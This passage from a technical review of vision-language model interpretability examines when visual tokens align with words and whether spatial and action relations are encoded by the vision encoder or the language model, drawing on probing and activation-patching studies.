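In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, starting with a word and constructing an image whose vectors resembled the word's vector. If the image then looked like the thing the word names, the word's vector and the image's vectors must have something specific in common.

For a word such as "octopus", they took its vector at a chosen layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average vector of 100 other words to remove what all words share. They likewise subtracted the average vector of a plain grey picture from the image's patch vectors, then combined the patches into one vector, giving more weight to those that resembled the word. Starting from grey, they adjusted the image over 600 steps to increase the cosine similarity between the word and image vectors.

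This kind of optimisation can easily produce a meaningless pattern that exploits a quirk of one model. To prevent that, Wybitul and colleagues built each image from components at different resolutions and added random shifts and noise at each step. They then asked GPT-5, which had not been used to make the images, to say in one word what each showed. They tested more than 100 concepts at seven of Gemma's 34 layers.

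At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of animals, about 70% of seasons, 50% of activities and 30% of celebrations. It failed to recognise famous people and nationalities at almost every layer. Recognition dropped sharply at layers 15 and 20 for nearly all the categories it had recognised earlier, and recovered only partly at layers 25 and 30.

Gemma may still represent objects in the middle of the network despite this collapse. In a separate test with photographs of apples and oranges, the researchers first averaged all the patches of each image. In roughly layers 15 to 22, the words "apple" and "orange" were then both more similar to white noise than to any of the photographs. When the researchers used only the most similar patch, "apple" still matched apples better than oranges at these layers. The collapse may therefore come from the way the method combines patches, though using a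 simple average instead of a weighted one did not remove it. In InternVL 3 8B, for which the researchers made only animal images, recognition did not collapse, and "apple" and "orange" matched the right photographs best at every layer.

The recognition rates are a lower bound on alignment. A recognisable octopus shows that the word and the image have matching vectors at that layer, but an unrecognisable image might mean either that the vectors don't match or that the optimisation failed to find a good picture. The results at layers 15 and 20 are therefore weak evidence of what Gemma encodes there.

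The rates also depend on a hint, because the questions given to GPT-5 named the category, as in "What animal is in the image if you had to guess?" Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals, at about 45% in layers 1 and 5. Activities fell to about 15% at layer 1. Wybitul and colleagues argue that guessing can't explain the results, since a hint still leaves dozens or hundreds of possible answers in most categories. This is convincing for animals but not for seasons. A random guess among four seasons is right 25% of the time, and a vaguely green picture might suggest spring or summer.

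Some of the images contained the written word instead of a picture of the thing, so GPT-5 could recognise the concept by reading it. The researchers did not count how often this happened, but they noticed it in many of the successful images of objects and cities when they gave no hint. These cases show an early link between a printed word and the same word as text, which differs from a link between the word and the object's appearance.

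The animal pictures remain good evidence that some visual features match an animal's name by layer 1. They do not show that the first layer produces the match, because the image has already passed through the whole vision encoder and the connector, which probably produce most of it.

### What one visual token carries

An object can match its name early even if most of its tokens do not. Fan and colleagues looked for such differences between tokens by grouping the visual tokens at the input of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model, and found three kinds. Sink tokens were nearly identical in every image, and some of them received a lot of attention later. Dead tokens were also very similar across images but received little attention. The remaining tokens, which Fan and colleagues call alive, varied with the image and made up about 60% of the total.

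Removing the sink tokens barely changed LLaVA's average score (52.8, compared with 52.7). Removing the dead tokens, about 30% of the total, raised it to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. Studies that average over all visual tokens therefore include many tokens that contribute nothing, which can make an object seem less aligned with its name than its best-aligned tokens are.

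To find out what the tokens encode, Fan and colleagues used EmbedLens, which lists the five input embeddings most similar to a visual token. Only about 2% of the tokens inside an object's box matched its label at the input. The share rose quickly over the first layers and levelled off at only about 10% after layer 7, much earlier than the peak that Neo and colleagues found with the logit lens in the same model.

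These percentages are lower than those from LatentLens mainly because the test is harder. EmbedLens required an exact match with the object's label, whereas LatentLens accepted any related word. COCO's label for a man in a striped shirt is "person", so a token that matches "shirt" or "stripes" would fail. The boxes also include some background.

Fan and colleagues then tested whether a single token can carry several properties at once. They made 70 images in which an object or a few printed characters fitted inside one patch, and asked the model what it was, what colour it was and how many there were. Thirty of the images showed objects, and the model recognised only six of these objects. For five of those six, it also gave the right colour and number. They conclude that one token can combine several properties before the language model processes it. They include shape among these properties,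 but they did not ask the model about shape.

Another weakness of the test is that fitting an object into one patch does not confine its information to one token, because the vision encoder lets every patch attend to every other. The adjacent tokens in the experiment by Neo and colleagues show how much information can spread this way. The model also answered after using all its layers, so a correct answer shows that the input contained enough information about the object and its colour, but not that the input's representation of either already resembled a word.

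The model also linked colours to objects poorly. When printed characters had a background colour different from the rest of the image, it often output the colour of the surroundings. So a token can contain colour information without linking it to the right object.

### What "first aligned" can mean

The earliest layer at which a visual token counts as aligned depends on how much work the test does to connect it to a word. A trained probe does the most, because it can learn any linear translation between vectors and labels. Suppose someone rotated every visual token by the same matrix $R$. A probe with weights $W$ could adapt perfectly by using $WR^{\top}$ instead, since

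$$WR^{\top}(Rh) = Wh$$

The tokens would no longer resemble any words, but the probe would be just as accurate. Judged by probe accuracy, an object's identity is available before the tokens reach the language model, since probes can recognise objects in photographs from the middle layers of CLIP's encoder.

Similarity to a word in context is a stricter standard because LatentLens learns no translation, yet many visual tokens meet it at the input of the language model. The synthesised animals in Gemma and the object-selective axes that Kitano and colleagues found in shallow layers also suggest that information about objects is present early. Being decodable as an output word is an even stricter standard, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B it becomes common only around layers 19 to 26. Those layers are a reasonable place to look for the point where a visual token could directly produce the object's name,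 but they are a poor estimate of when the model first has information about the object.

The order in which layers became interpretable during training supports the view that visual tokens align with words from the input onward. Krojer and colleagues saved checkpoints of one model while its connector was training. After 1,000 steps, 67% of visual tokens were interpretable at layers 0 and 1, but only 17% were in the deeper layers. By step 6,000, both figures were about 75%. If the language model had to translate visual tokens gradually into something like words, we would expect the deeper layers to improve first.

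Words for objects and for one kind of attribute, colour, both match visual tokens at the language model's input, so neither clearly appears before the other. Among the words that LatentLens matched to visual tokens, nouns made up about 45 to 50% at all depths. Colour words made up 5 to 6% in the early layers and about 3% in the late ones, and words for shape and texture stayed below 1%. These shares can't show which property the tokens encode more strongly, because Visual Genome's descriptions mostly name objects.

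## Whether spatial relations are computed in the language model or inherited from the vision encoder

An object's name or colour can match a single visual token, but a relation like "left of" involves two objects, which usually cover different tokens. If relations come last, the language model should work them out after it has identified both objects. Two research groups tested where spatial information comes from, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One found that VLMs attach locations to the words of the question and then reason in text, while the other found that most of the information about layout comes from the vision encoder.

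### How two positions make a relation

Suppose the visual tokens form a grid with 12 columns, the cup is in column 3 and the plate is in column 9. Each column number gives one object's position, and the difference between them gives the relation. Here 3 − 9 = −6, and the minus sign means that the cup is left of the plate.

The same subtraction can work on a model's vectors. Suppose the vector $h_o$ of an object is the sum of a part $c_o$ that encodes what the object is and a part that encodes its position $p_o$:

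$$h_o = c_o + M\psi(p_o)$$

Here $\psi$ turns a position into a vector and $M$ is a fixed matrix. A linear probe with weights $w$ that receives the difference between two such vectors computes

$$w^\top(h_{\text{cup}} - h_{\text{plate}}) = w^\top(c_{\text{cup}} - c_{\text{plate}}) + w^\top M\big(\psi(p_{\text{cup}}) - \psi(p_{\text{plate}})\big)$$

Training can find weights that make the first term nearly zero and the second proportional to the horizontal distance. The probe then compares the two positions itself, so it can decode "left of" from a layer at which the model has encoded the positions but has not compared them.

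An object's rank in a row is closer to a relation than its position is. Whether a square is the leftmost of three depends on where the other two are, so a vector that encodes its rank must contain information about them. Several experiments below use rows of three objects, and their interpretation depends on whether they measure rank or only position.

### Locations attached to words

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, began by tracing how location information moves through the language model. They gave a model a photograph and a question such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a cat. Then they ran the same question with the photograph mirrored, which reverses the right answer. At one layer, they replaced some of the vectors in the first run with those from the second and let the model finish. They measured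 the effect as

$$\text{belief shift} = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{swapped}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{mirrored}}}$$

where each $P$ is the score for the answer that was right for the original photograph. A value of 0 means that the swap had no effect, and 1 means that the model answered as if it had seen the mirrored photograph.

Swapping all the visual tokens had a strong effect in the early layers that faded with depth, while swapping all the text tokens had an increasing effect in the later layers. Swapping only the words for the two objects changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. Before that band, the objects' locations had presumably not yet reached these words, and after it, the model had probably passed the information on to other text tokens.

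In the study's control experiment, the researchers changed the photograph's colours instead of mirroring it, and the scores varied erratically between about −20 and 20. This control is less informative than it looks, because new colours barely change the model's answer about whether a dog is left of a cat. The denominator of the formula is therefore close to zero, and small fluctuations produce huge scores. The mirror results don't depend on this control, because mirroring makes the two runs give clearly different answers.

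To isolate the location information, Kang and colleagues placed rendered objects on a 4 × 4 grid over natural backgrounds and asked questions such as "Is there a bottle?" For each object $o$ at grid position $(i,j)$, they took the vector $\phi_\ell(o;i,j)$ of the object's word at layer $\ell$. They subtracted the object's mean vector over all 16 positions, then averaged the result over $N$ objects:

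$$\Delta_\ell(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\phi_\ell(o_n;i,j) - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i',j'}\phi_\ell(o_n;i',j')\right]$$

The first subtraction removes the part of the vector for "bottle" that is the same at every position. Averaging over objects then removes what is specific to bottles at one position, leaving a spatial ID, a vector for a place in the picture. When the researchers projected the 16 spatial IDs onto a horizontal and a vertical direction, the IDs formed an approximate grid in the middle layers, and the word "left" lay closer to the leftmost ones. The question about the bottle did not concern its location, so the model attaches location to an object's word even when the answer does not depend on it.

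Spatial IDs also affect answers. On ordinary photographs, adding the ID for a place on the right to the word for an object, and subtracting the ID for the mirrored place on the left, made the model favour "right". The effect was greatest in the middle layers. It also extended to questions about whether one object was near another or between two others, as expected if the model computes these relations from the objects' locations.

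Kang and colleagues then tried to reverse the left-right answers of 11 models. The spatial IDs flipped a median of about 64% of answers, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The gap between the two rates shows the effect of location, since random vectors also flip many answers. The largest models they tested had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

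In LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, the horizontal order implied by the spatial IDs deviated more from the true order on questions that the models got wrong. The researchers also blurred parts of the photographs. Blurring the object, compared with blurring other places, affected LLaVA more on questions it got right than on those it got wrong, which suggests that its vision encoder had failed to find the object when it answered wrongly. Llama showed no such difference, so its errors more likely arose when the language model moved information from the image to the words.

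None of this shows that the language model computes the locations itself, and the study's own explanation suggests otherwise. In its simplified model, an attention head at the word "bottle" finds the bottle's visual token and copies its vector. If that vector is a sum of content and position, as in the equation above, the averaging removes the content and leaves

$$\Delta_\ell(i,j) \approx M\left(\psi(i,j) - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i',j'}\psi(i',j')\right)$$

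A spatial ID is then a translated copy of position information already in the visual token. In support of this, a linear map restricted to three dimensions could predict at least about 85% of the variation in spatial IDs from position encodings.

### Positions used to find colours and shapes

Experiments by Assouel and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-VL-7B also uses an object's position as an index, first locating the relevant object and then retrieving the colour and shape found there. This is a possible answer to the binding problem, because the model can link "red" and "square" to the same object if it retrieves them from the same place.

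The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible by patching one head's output at a time. Suppose a picture shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, with the unfinished caption "This is an image with a red square and a". The model should continue with "blue", which requires the index for the right side. In a second picture the objects are swapped, so the same caption requires the index for the left side. If a head carries the index, copying its output from the second run into the first should direct the model to the left side of the first picture, where the red square is. Heads in layers 18 to 21 had this effect.

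In the test of the retrieval step, the second picture kept the red square in place but replaced the blue circle with, for example, a green star, so the index was the same in both runs and only the retrieved content differed. Copying the outputs of heads in layers 21 to 27 made the model favour "green". These heads attended mainly to the patches of the object that the model was about to describe, whereas the earlier heads attended mainly to the caption's description of the previous object. Each test used only 50 pairs, but the two groups of layers agree well with the last-token patterns described earlier.

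This mechanism also helps explain some binding errors. In a 4 × 4 grid of objects, the model described the missing object correctly 79% of the time when the objects had very different colours and shapes, and 59% of the time when they had many colours and shapes in common. The vectors encoded position less clearly in the second case. Assouel and colleagues replaced the last token's vector at layer 18 with the average from the easier pictures in which the missing object was in the same place, which raised accuracy to 70%. Because they chose the average using the true position, the replacement itself supplied the correct location. The intervention therefore shows that a clearer index would help, but not why the original one was poor.

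Such an index encodes a position, not a relation between two objects. The study also leaves open whether the language model creates these indices or receives them with the visual tokens.

### Layout that arrives with the visual tokens

Cui and colleagues studied this question using pictures of three coloured squares, shapes or everyday objects in a row or column. A typical prompt began "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". Their last-token patching, described earlier, showed that the last token in Qwen2-VL-7B carries the target's place in the row before it carries the colour. The same order appeared in all five models they tested, though at different layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, the place appeared at layers 22 to 25 of 36.

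To find the source of this information, the researchers trained linear probes on the squares' visual tokens after the connector, before the language model had processed them. The probes identified each square's place in the row almost perfectly. Applied to the empty background, the same probes also classified tokens above and below the left square as "left", and their labels formed vertical strips across the picture, each aligned with one object.

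The strips affected the answer. For example, one picture might show a red, a green and a blue square from left to right, and a second picture the same squares with red and blue swapped. The researchers replaced the red square's tokens in the first picture with those from the second, where the red square was on the right, and did the same for blue. This kept the colours in their original order in the token sequence but reversed the layout information. When asked which colour is to the left of green, the model should still output "red" if it uses the order of the tokens and "blue" if it uses the swapped layout information.

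Swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer, but swapping them together with the tokens of their background strips did, even at the input of the language model. No language-model layer had run at that point, so the layout information must have come from the encoder and connector. The result also held for diagonal rows, realistic backgrounds and photographs of three objects that the researchers had assembled from existing pairs.

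The probes read layout information from the squares' own tokens, so its absence there cannot explain the result. A more plausible explanation is that the background tokens carry this information too. If the square's tokens indicate "right" while all the background tokens around it still indicate "left", the more numerous background tokens can outweigh them. Experiments that patch only an object's tokens, as is common in this field, could then miss information that the model uses.

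In some encoders, the strips come from position vectors added to the patches. Gemma 3's encoder adds a learned position vector to every patch before its first layer, and patches in the same column appear to share part of that vector. At layer 0, a probe gave the correct label a probability of 0.90 on background tokens in the object's column, compared with 0.20 elsewhere. Qwen2-VL's encoder adds no such vector and uses position only when it computes attention. In that encoder, the probe performed at chance at layer 0, and the strips formed over the first five to ten layers.

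### What the language model can rebuild

The language model may be able to work out the layout even when the encoder does not supply it. To test this, Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those from an empty picture. This kept the colours but removed the encoder's information about order. In Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy on coloured squares fell from 100% to 60%, compared with 33% for guessing.

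On the questions the model still answered correctly, swapping the squares' tokens alone now changed the answer, but only at layers 11 to 20. The language model had evidently computed the squares' order itself by then and stored it in their tokens. It could do this because the tokens were still in their usual positions in its input, and its attention depends on position.

Other models combined the two sources differently:

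| Model | Layers at which swapping the strips changes the answer | Layers at which the language model's own order changes it, once the encoder's is gone | Accuracy on squares, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | from the input to about layer 23 | 11–20 | 100%, 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | from layer 1 | 12–23 | 100%, not reported |
| Pixtral-12B | 8–17 | 8–17 | 55%, 41% |

In Qwen3-VL, swapping the strips at the input had no effect, but swapping them after layer 1 did. The model also adds encoder features in the first language-model layers, and these probably restored the original layout after the input swap. The language model's own order appears much later, so the encoder remains the likely source of the spatial relations.

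Mistral's VLM Pixtral is an exception. The encoder's layout had no measurable effect on its answers, and the language model itself seems to construct the order. Pixtral's accuracy before any intervention was only 55%, which may mean that this method works less well than using a layout from the encoder. But removing the encoder's information did not consistently lower Pixtral's accuracy, and on coloured shapes it rose from 55 to 78%.

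A square's vector in the encoder contains information about its surroundings as well as its absolute position. The researchers made two versions of each row, shifted so that the rightmost square in one occupied the same pixels as the leftmost square in the other. A single probe trained on both versions has to give this location two different labels, which it can't do from absolute position alone. By layer 10 of the encoder, the probe's accuracy over all the squares was about 99% in both Gemma and Qwen2-VL.

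This is the best evidence that something like a relation exists before the language model, but it does not show a general code for rank. There were only two layouts, and the test pictures differed from the training pictures in colour. The probe could have learned to identify the layout and combined this with the square's absolute position. A code for rank alone would have transferred perfectly between layouts, but when the researchers trained the probe on one layout and tested it on the other, its accuracy was between 0 and 10% in Gemma and between 17 and 60% in Qwen2-VL.

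They also patched the model with strips from mirrored and shifted pictures, for which rank and absolute position predicted different answers. The model gave substantial probability to both answers when the information came from the encoder, but almost all the probability to the answer predicted by rank when it came from the language model's own reconstruction. The language model's information is therefore closer to a relation than the encoder's, though it influences the answers less.

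### Strengthening the layout in photographs

Coloured squares on a plain canvas are far simpler than photographs, where it is hard to build pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect. Cui and colleagues therefore used a cruder intervention on photographs from COCO. They took the directions that their probes had learned for left, right, above and below, and added them to every visual token with strength $\alpha$. If failures come from a weak layout signal, this should correct some of them. The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right:

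| Added vectors and choice of $\alpha$ | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layout directions, best strength for each question | 40.2% | 54.5% |
| Random directions, best strength for each question | 9.6% | 13.1% |
| Layout directions, one strength for all questions | 26.8% | 42.6% |
| Random directions, one strength for all questions | 7.7% | 13.1% |

The first row overstates the practical benefit because choosing the strength required knowing the right answer. But the comparison with random directions is fair in both cases, and it shows that the layout directions have a specific effect. Directions learned from the assembled photographs also worked on COCO, where they corrected 48% of Qwen2-VL-2B's left-right failures, about as many as directions learned on COCO itself (47%). Directions for left and right even corrected a third of its failures on above and below.

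These rates count only corrected errors. When the researchers repeated the test on all the questions, using an intervention strength of 6, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%. Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because the intervention also made 18.5% of its correct answers wrong.

How the intervention works is also unclear. According to the published formula, it adds the same vector to every visual token in a picture. That leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, so it can't supply information about which object is on the left. It might instead change how strongly later layers respond to layout information already present. The experiment is good evidence that these directions affect spatial answers in photographs, but weaker evidence that the failures were due to missing layout information in the encoder's output.

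### Relations in vision encoders without a language model

If layout comes from the encoder, we should be able to read relations from encoders with no language model attached. *SpaRRTa* (Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested this with realistic computer-generated scenes, such as a camel, a cactus and a person in a desert. A probe had to classify one object as left of, right of, in front of or behind another. One version of the task defined these directions from the camera's viewpoint, and the other defined them from the viewpoint of the person in the scene.

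The results depended on how the probe used the patches. One kind averaged all the patches into a single vector. Another used four learned queries, each of which could attend to different patches. The figures below are accuracies averaged over five environments:

| Encoder | Camera's view, averaged patches | Camera's view, four queries | Person's view, averaged patches | Person's view, four queries |
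|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 41.3% | 63.5% | 37.0% | 53.4% |
| DINOv2-Large | 69.7% | 95.2% | 51.7% | 74.9% |
| VGGT | 56.0% | 96.2% | 44.3% | 76.7% |

VGGT starts from DINOv2's weights and learns to predict depth, camera positions and the movement of points. CLIP's smaller size alone does not explain its poor results, since a DINOv2 encoder of the same size averaged 93.2% in the second column. This fits the finding that LLaVA-1.5, which uses a larger CLIP encoder, often answers spatial questions wrongly when its encoder apparently failed to locate the object.

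Kargin and colleagues also trained the probe with four queries on the output of each layer in the two large encoders, which have 24 layers each. Accuracy rose steadily through the early layers and levelled off, with the best results at layers 18 and 20, then fell slightly towards the output. These relative depths of 0.75 and 0.83 do not show that relations come last, because they mark where accuracy peaks rather than where it first exceeds a threshold, and accuracy was already high well before the peak.

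The probe may also do much of the comparing. Its queries often attended to the two objects separately, and a classifier then combined the results. The classifier could have subtracted one object's position from the other's, so the result does not show that the encoder had represented "left of". The attention inside VGGT better suggests that an encoder trained on 3D tasks may begin to relate objects to each other in its later layers. In layers 15 to 24, an object's patches attended less to the object itself and more to other objects than they did in DINOv2.

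Most of the probes were specific to one set of three objects, and they transferred imperfectly to new objects. A probe trained on a camel and a cactus needed some more examples to work well with a camel and a barrel. This suggests that the encoder doesn't have a clean code for "left of" independent of the objects.

### Relations in three dimensions

The experiments with squares measured positions in a flat picture. In a real scene, a cup can appear higher in the picture because it is on a shelf or farther away on the same table. In *SpatialProbe*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in 18 VLMs with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using simulated tabletop scenes from 15 camera angles. They asked the models whether one object was to the left or right of another, nearer or farther than it, or above or below it.

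They trained linear probes at four points on the way from the picture to the answer. The scores are rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect accuracy:

| Where the probe reads | Input to the probe | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the connector | difference between the two objects' vectors | 87.7 |
| Visual tokens inside the language model | difference between the two objects' vectors | 93.9 |
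| Words for the objects in the question | difference between the two words' vectors | 86.1 |
| Last token before the answer | that token's vector | 84.5 |
| The model's own answer | none | 51 |

In the first three rows, the researchers subtract one object's vector from the other's and give the probe the difference. The high score at the connector therefore shows that the encoder supplies enough information about position to determine the relation. The language model raises the score on the visual tokens by only about six points. In the fourth row, the probe receives a single vector, so the model itself must already have combined the information about the two objects.

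To see where the model uses these vectors, Yang and colleagues then moved them towards the average for a different answer and compared the effect with that of a random change of the same size. For above and below, editing the image's vectors raised the rate of the targeted answer by about 37 percentage points more than random edits did. For the other two relations, editing the vectors for the words in the question was effective, with gains over random edits of about 15 points for left and right and 24 points for near and far. So where location affects the answer depends on the spatial relation, even in the same models.

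A separate test shows that the language model can change a relation by itself. The question described a movement, such as moving the cup 20 cm to the right, and asked for the new relation. The vision encoder never receives this text. The researchers measured how often the vectors reflected the new relation, beyond what the description alone would produce. This score was close to zero at the visual tokens, even when the description came before the image, but it was 12.2 points at the object's word and 27.6 at the last token. The language model can therefore revise an object's location at the text tokens, as the account based on spatial IDs would suggest.

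Models do not always use the relation that their vectors encode. On questions about above and below, they answered correctly 90.0% of the time when the higher object in the scene was also higher in the picture, but only 34.8% of the time when it was not. The probes were right at least 81% of the time in both cases. The models seem to rely on height in the picture despite encoding better information. Kang and colleagues found a related effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B: shifting an object's spatial ID up or down also changed the model's answers about which object was in front and which was behind.

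### How far the two accounts agree

The two accounts are largely compatible because they concern different steps. Cui and colleagues found that layout information originates in the vision encoder in most of the models they studied. Kang and colleagues found that when a model answers a question, it stores the objects' locations on the words for those objects. In a single model, the encoder can produce visual tokens with layout information, attention can then copy each object's location to its word in the middle layers, and later layers can compare the two locations.

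The two experiments appear to conflict on how long the visual tokens remain important. They lost their influence after the middle layers in the mirror experiment, but swapping strips still worked until about layer 23 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B. This is probably because the experiments asked different questions. Once the model has the locations of a dog and a cat, it needs nothing more from the image to say whether the dog is left or right of the cat, whereas a model asked for the colour of the square on the left must still get the colour from the image after locating the square.

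Because the question usually follows the image, the visual tokens cannot depend on which objects the user will ask about. The positions of ten objects are enough to determine "left of" for all 90 ordered pairs, so the model doesn't need to encode each relation in advance. It does have to select the right pair, which it can only do after the question arrives.

Findings still differ on how much the language model adds to the layout on the visual tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the language model's contribution seems to be a backup that becomes visible when the encoder's information is missing. In Pixtral, it is apparently the main source. In Qwen3-VL, the number of position-selective axes grows in the deeper layers, which would fit a language model that strengthens the layout, though no experiment has linked those axes to the model's answers.

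The view that relations come last holds for the comparisons users ask for, but not for layout. In Gemma 3, patches contain position information before the encoder's first layer, when no part of the network can have recognised an object. Comparison happens late because the model must first match each name in the question to a place in the picture. Assouel and colleagues found signs of this matching at the words of a caption, as described earlier, and tested it by swapping the position information that two objects' visual tokens passed on in layers 5 to 15. After the swap, the model often retrieved the wrong object's colour.

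In the two-stage pattern that Lepori and colleagues found in fine-tuned encoders, the comparison also followed the encoding of the things being compared. But a layer profile for "left of" can support either order, depending on the probe's input. A probe that receives the difference between two objects' vectors will succeed as soon as both positions are readable, which can be before the language model begins. If the probe receives only the last token's vector, it can't succeed until the model has processed the question and compared the two objects itself.

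## When actions and other non-spatial relations become readable

The positions of two objects determine whether one is left of the other, but not whether a man is holding a cup or just standing next to it. So finding the layers where a model encodes locations, for example by attaching spatial IDs to words, doesn't show where it encodes actions. The evidence on actions is also limited. For photographs, it comes mainly from a 2020 study of two older models and a 2026 test with 50 samples, neither of which fully separated the action from the objects involved.

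### Why object names predict the verb

*An Interpretable Model for Scene Graph Generation* (2018) points out that the relation between a person and a horse is likely to be "ride", "walk" or "feed" and unlikely to be "wear". *Neural Motifs* tested its lookup of relations from object names as a standalone relation model, using names from a detector. A version that also checked whether the two boxes overlapped beat the best earlier relation model by an average of 1.4 points of recall.

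A probe can often predict the relation between two objects from their categories alone. Suppose it receives the vectors of a man and a horse and has to identify the relation between them. If most men near horses in the training photographs are riding them, the probe can usually predict "riding" correctly by learning which vectors belong to men and horses. Its accuracy at each layer would then show where object categories become readable, rather than where the relation does. It would also predict "riding" for a man leading a horse by the reins.

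To study "left of", researchers can mirror a photograph, which reverses the relation but keeps the objects the same. No such simple edit turns "holding" into "standing next to", so they need photographs of the same kinds of object in different relations. These are hard to collect from a dataset where few relations are semantic.

Labels for actions are also incomplete. *RelateAnything* notes that a person riding a horse is also sitting on it, even if the annotators wrote only "riding". A probe that correctly answers "sitting on" would then be marked wrong. The same paper found that training a model to predict relations made object identity clearer in its image features but did not create features specific to relations. This fits the idea that a region's vector mostly encodes what the object is, and that the relation has to come from the pair of regions.

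### Two relation probes from 2020

Cao and colleagues trained two probes at every layer of UNITER and LXMERT, using pairs of regions from Visual Genome. One probe had to tell whether two regions were related at all, which guessing gets right 50% of the time. The other had to choose among about 30 frequent relations, which guessing gets right 3.3% of the time. These included actions such as "eating" but also spatial relations such as "on", and the scores don't separate the two kinds. Each probe combined the vectors $e_i^k$ and $e_j^k$ of the two regions at layer $k$:

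$$p_k(c \mid i,j) \propto w_c^{\top}\left(W_1 e_i^k \odot W_2 e_j^k\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A large product can mean that the first vector looks like a person's and the second like a horse's, so this kind of probe is well suited to learning typical pairs.

The models received a short caption with each image. In a control, they received a caption that belonged to something else. The table shows the accuracy in UNITER, in percent:

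| Layer | Are they related? | Which relation? | Which relation, with the wrong caption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's features | 76.95 | 36.38 | 36.38 |
| 1 | 77.18 | 37.70 | 37.31 |
| 2 | 79.56 | 42.22 | 37.55 |
| 3 | 82.28 | 43.02 | 37.05 |
| 4 | 83.24 | 45.88 | 37.66 |
| 5 | 84.45 | 47.67 | 37.49 |
| 6 | 84.35 | 46.46 | 37.54 |
| 7 | 84.13 | 45.67 | 37.51 |
| 8 | 83.95 | 45.32 | 37.71 |
| 9 | 85.98 | 54.35 | 37.71 |
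| 10 | 86.35 | 55.66 | 37.06 |
| 11 | 86.19 | 56.64 | 36.72 |
| 12 | 86.07 | 55.22 | 36.65 |

The first row shows how well the relation can be predicted from the objects alone. The second probe, using only the detector's features, before any layer of UNITER had run, was right eleven times as often as guessing.

### How the threshold moves the onset

These profiles seem to show that UNITER encodes whether two regions are related before it encodes how. To check this, one can set the threshold at a share $q$ of the rise from layer 1 to the best layer:

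$$T = A_1 + q\,(A_{\max} - A_1)$$

For the first probe, accuracy rises from 77.18 to 86.35%, so half of the rise is at 81.77%, which the profile passes at layer 3. For the second, it rises from 37.70 to 56.64%, so half is at 47.17%, which the profile passes at layer 5. Other thresholds give other onsets:

| Threshold | Are they related? | Which relation? |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the rise | layer 2 | layer 3 |
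| 50% of the rise | layer 3 | layer 5 |
| 75% of the rise | layer 5 | layer 9 |
| 90% of the rise | layer 9 | layer 10 |
| Halfway from guessing to perfect | layer 1 | layer 9 |

The first probe reaches the threshold earlier in every row, by between one and eight layers. Measuring only up to layer 10 would remove its lead at the 90% threshold, because the second profile's rise would be smaller and both profiles would pass at layer 9. At the 50% threshold, the second profile falls back below at layers 6 to 8, so a rule requiring it to stay above would move its onset from layer 5 to layer 9.

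The lead may also come largely from a difference in task difficulty. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among 30, so the first probe could succeed earlier even if both kinds of information built up together in the model.

### What the caption contributed

When UNITER was given the wrong caption, the second probe's accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of its accuracy on the detector's features. Nearly all of the rise to 56.64% therefore depended on the matching caption. Visual Genome's relation labels come from captions like these, so the caption may well have contained the answer, as in "man riding horse". Attention could then have carried that information to the image regions.

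The nine-point jump at layer 9 fits this explanation. In a separate test on different captioned photographs, Cao and colleagues looked for the attention heads in which image regions attended most to the phrases describing them. For six of seven kinds of phrase, the strongest head was in layer 9. But a wrong caption could also have disrupted the model, so a run without a caption would have been a cleaner control.

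The caption's influence is easier to see in LXMERT, which keeps the image regions separate from the caption until layer 6. In the first five layers, both probes did about as well as on the detector's features. At layer 6, accuracy rose from 74.75% to 87.00% on whether two regions were related, and from 36.45% to 67.82% on which relation they had. Both probes reach every threshold in the table defined as a share of the rise at layer 6, so LXMERT doesn't show the order found in UNITER.

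With the wrong caption, the first probe still reached 87.03% at layer 6, but the second fell to 13.20%, far below its accuracy on the detector's features. The image-region vectors evidently changed with the text. These experiments are good evidence that both models combined captions with image regions, but weak evidence about where either model recognised an action in the picture itself.

### Reading verbs from visual tokens

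*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) looks for verbs in the visual tokens of current models. Like the logit lens, the method turns a vector into scores for words, but it first runs the vector through the remaining layers of the language model. The token can attend only to itself in these layers, so no information from other positions enters. From 80% of the network's depth onward, the method also scales down what each layer adds, because late layers push vectors towards the next word.

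For a relation such as "man holding pole", the researchers applied the lens to the visual tokens that covered the man and the pole. A layer counted as successful if "hold" was among the ten highest-scoring words for at least one of these tokens. In the table, the first number is the average share of layers that succeeded, and the second is the average relative depth of the first success, both in percent:

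| Model | Objects | Colours | Attributes in photographs | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1 / 13.7 | 59.3 / 18.5 | 40.4 / 39.8 | 18.9 / 68.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.8 / 8.9 | 61.6 / 15.7 | 57.1 / 27.9 | 26.5 / 52.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.4 / 14.9 | 66.9 / 13.3 | 51.5 / 34.8 | 19.2 / 68.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 87.3 / 10.4 | 83.0 / 9.5 | 63.4 / 29.6 | 33.4 / 53.3 |
| Show-o2-7B | 96.0 / 5.3 | 88.8 / 8.9 | 81.3 / 14.0 | 50.4 / 39.8 |
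| Gemma 4 12B | 66.9 / 26.1 | 28.7 / 52.5 | 49.1 / 38.0 | 16.9 / 59.4 |

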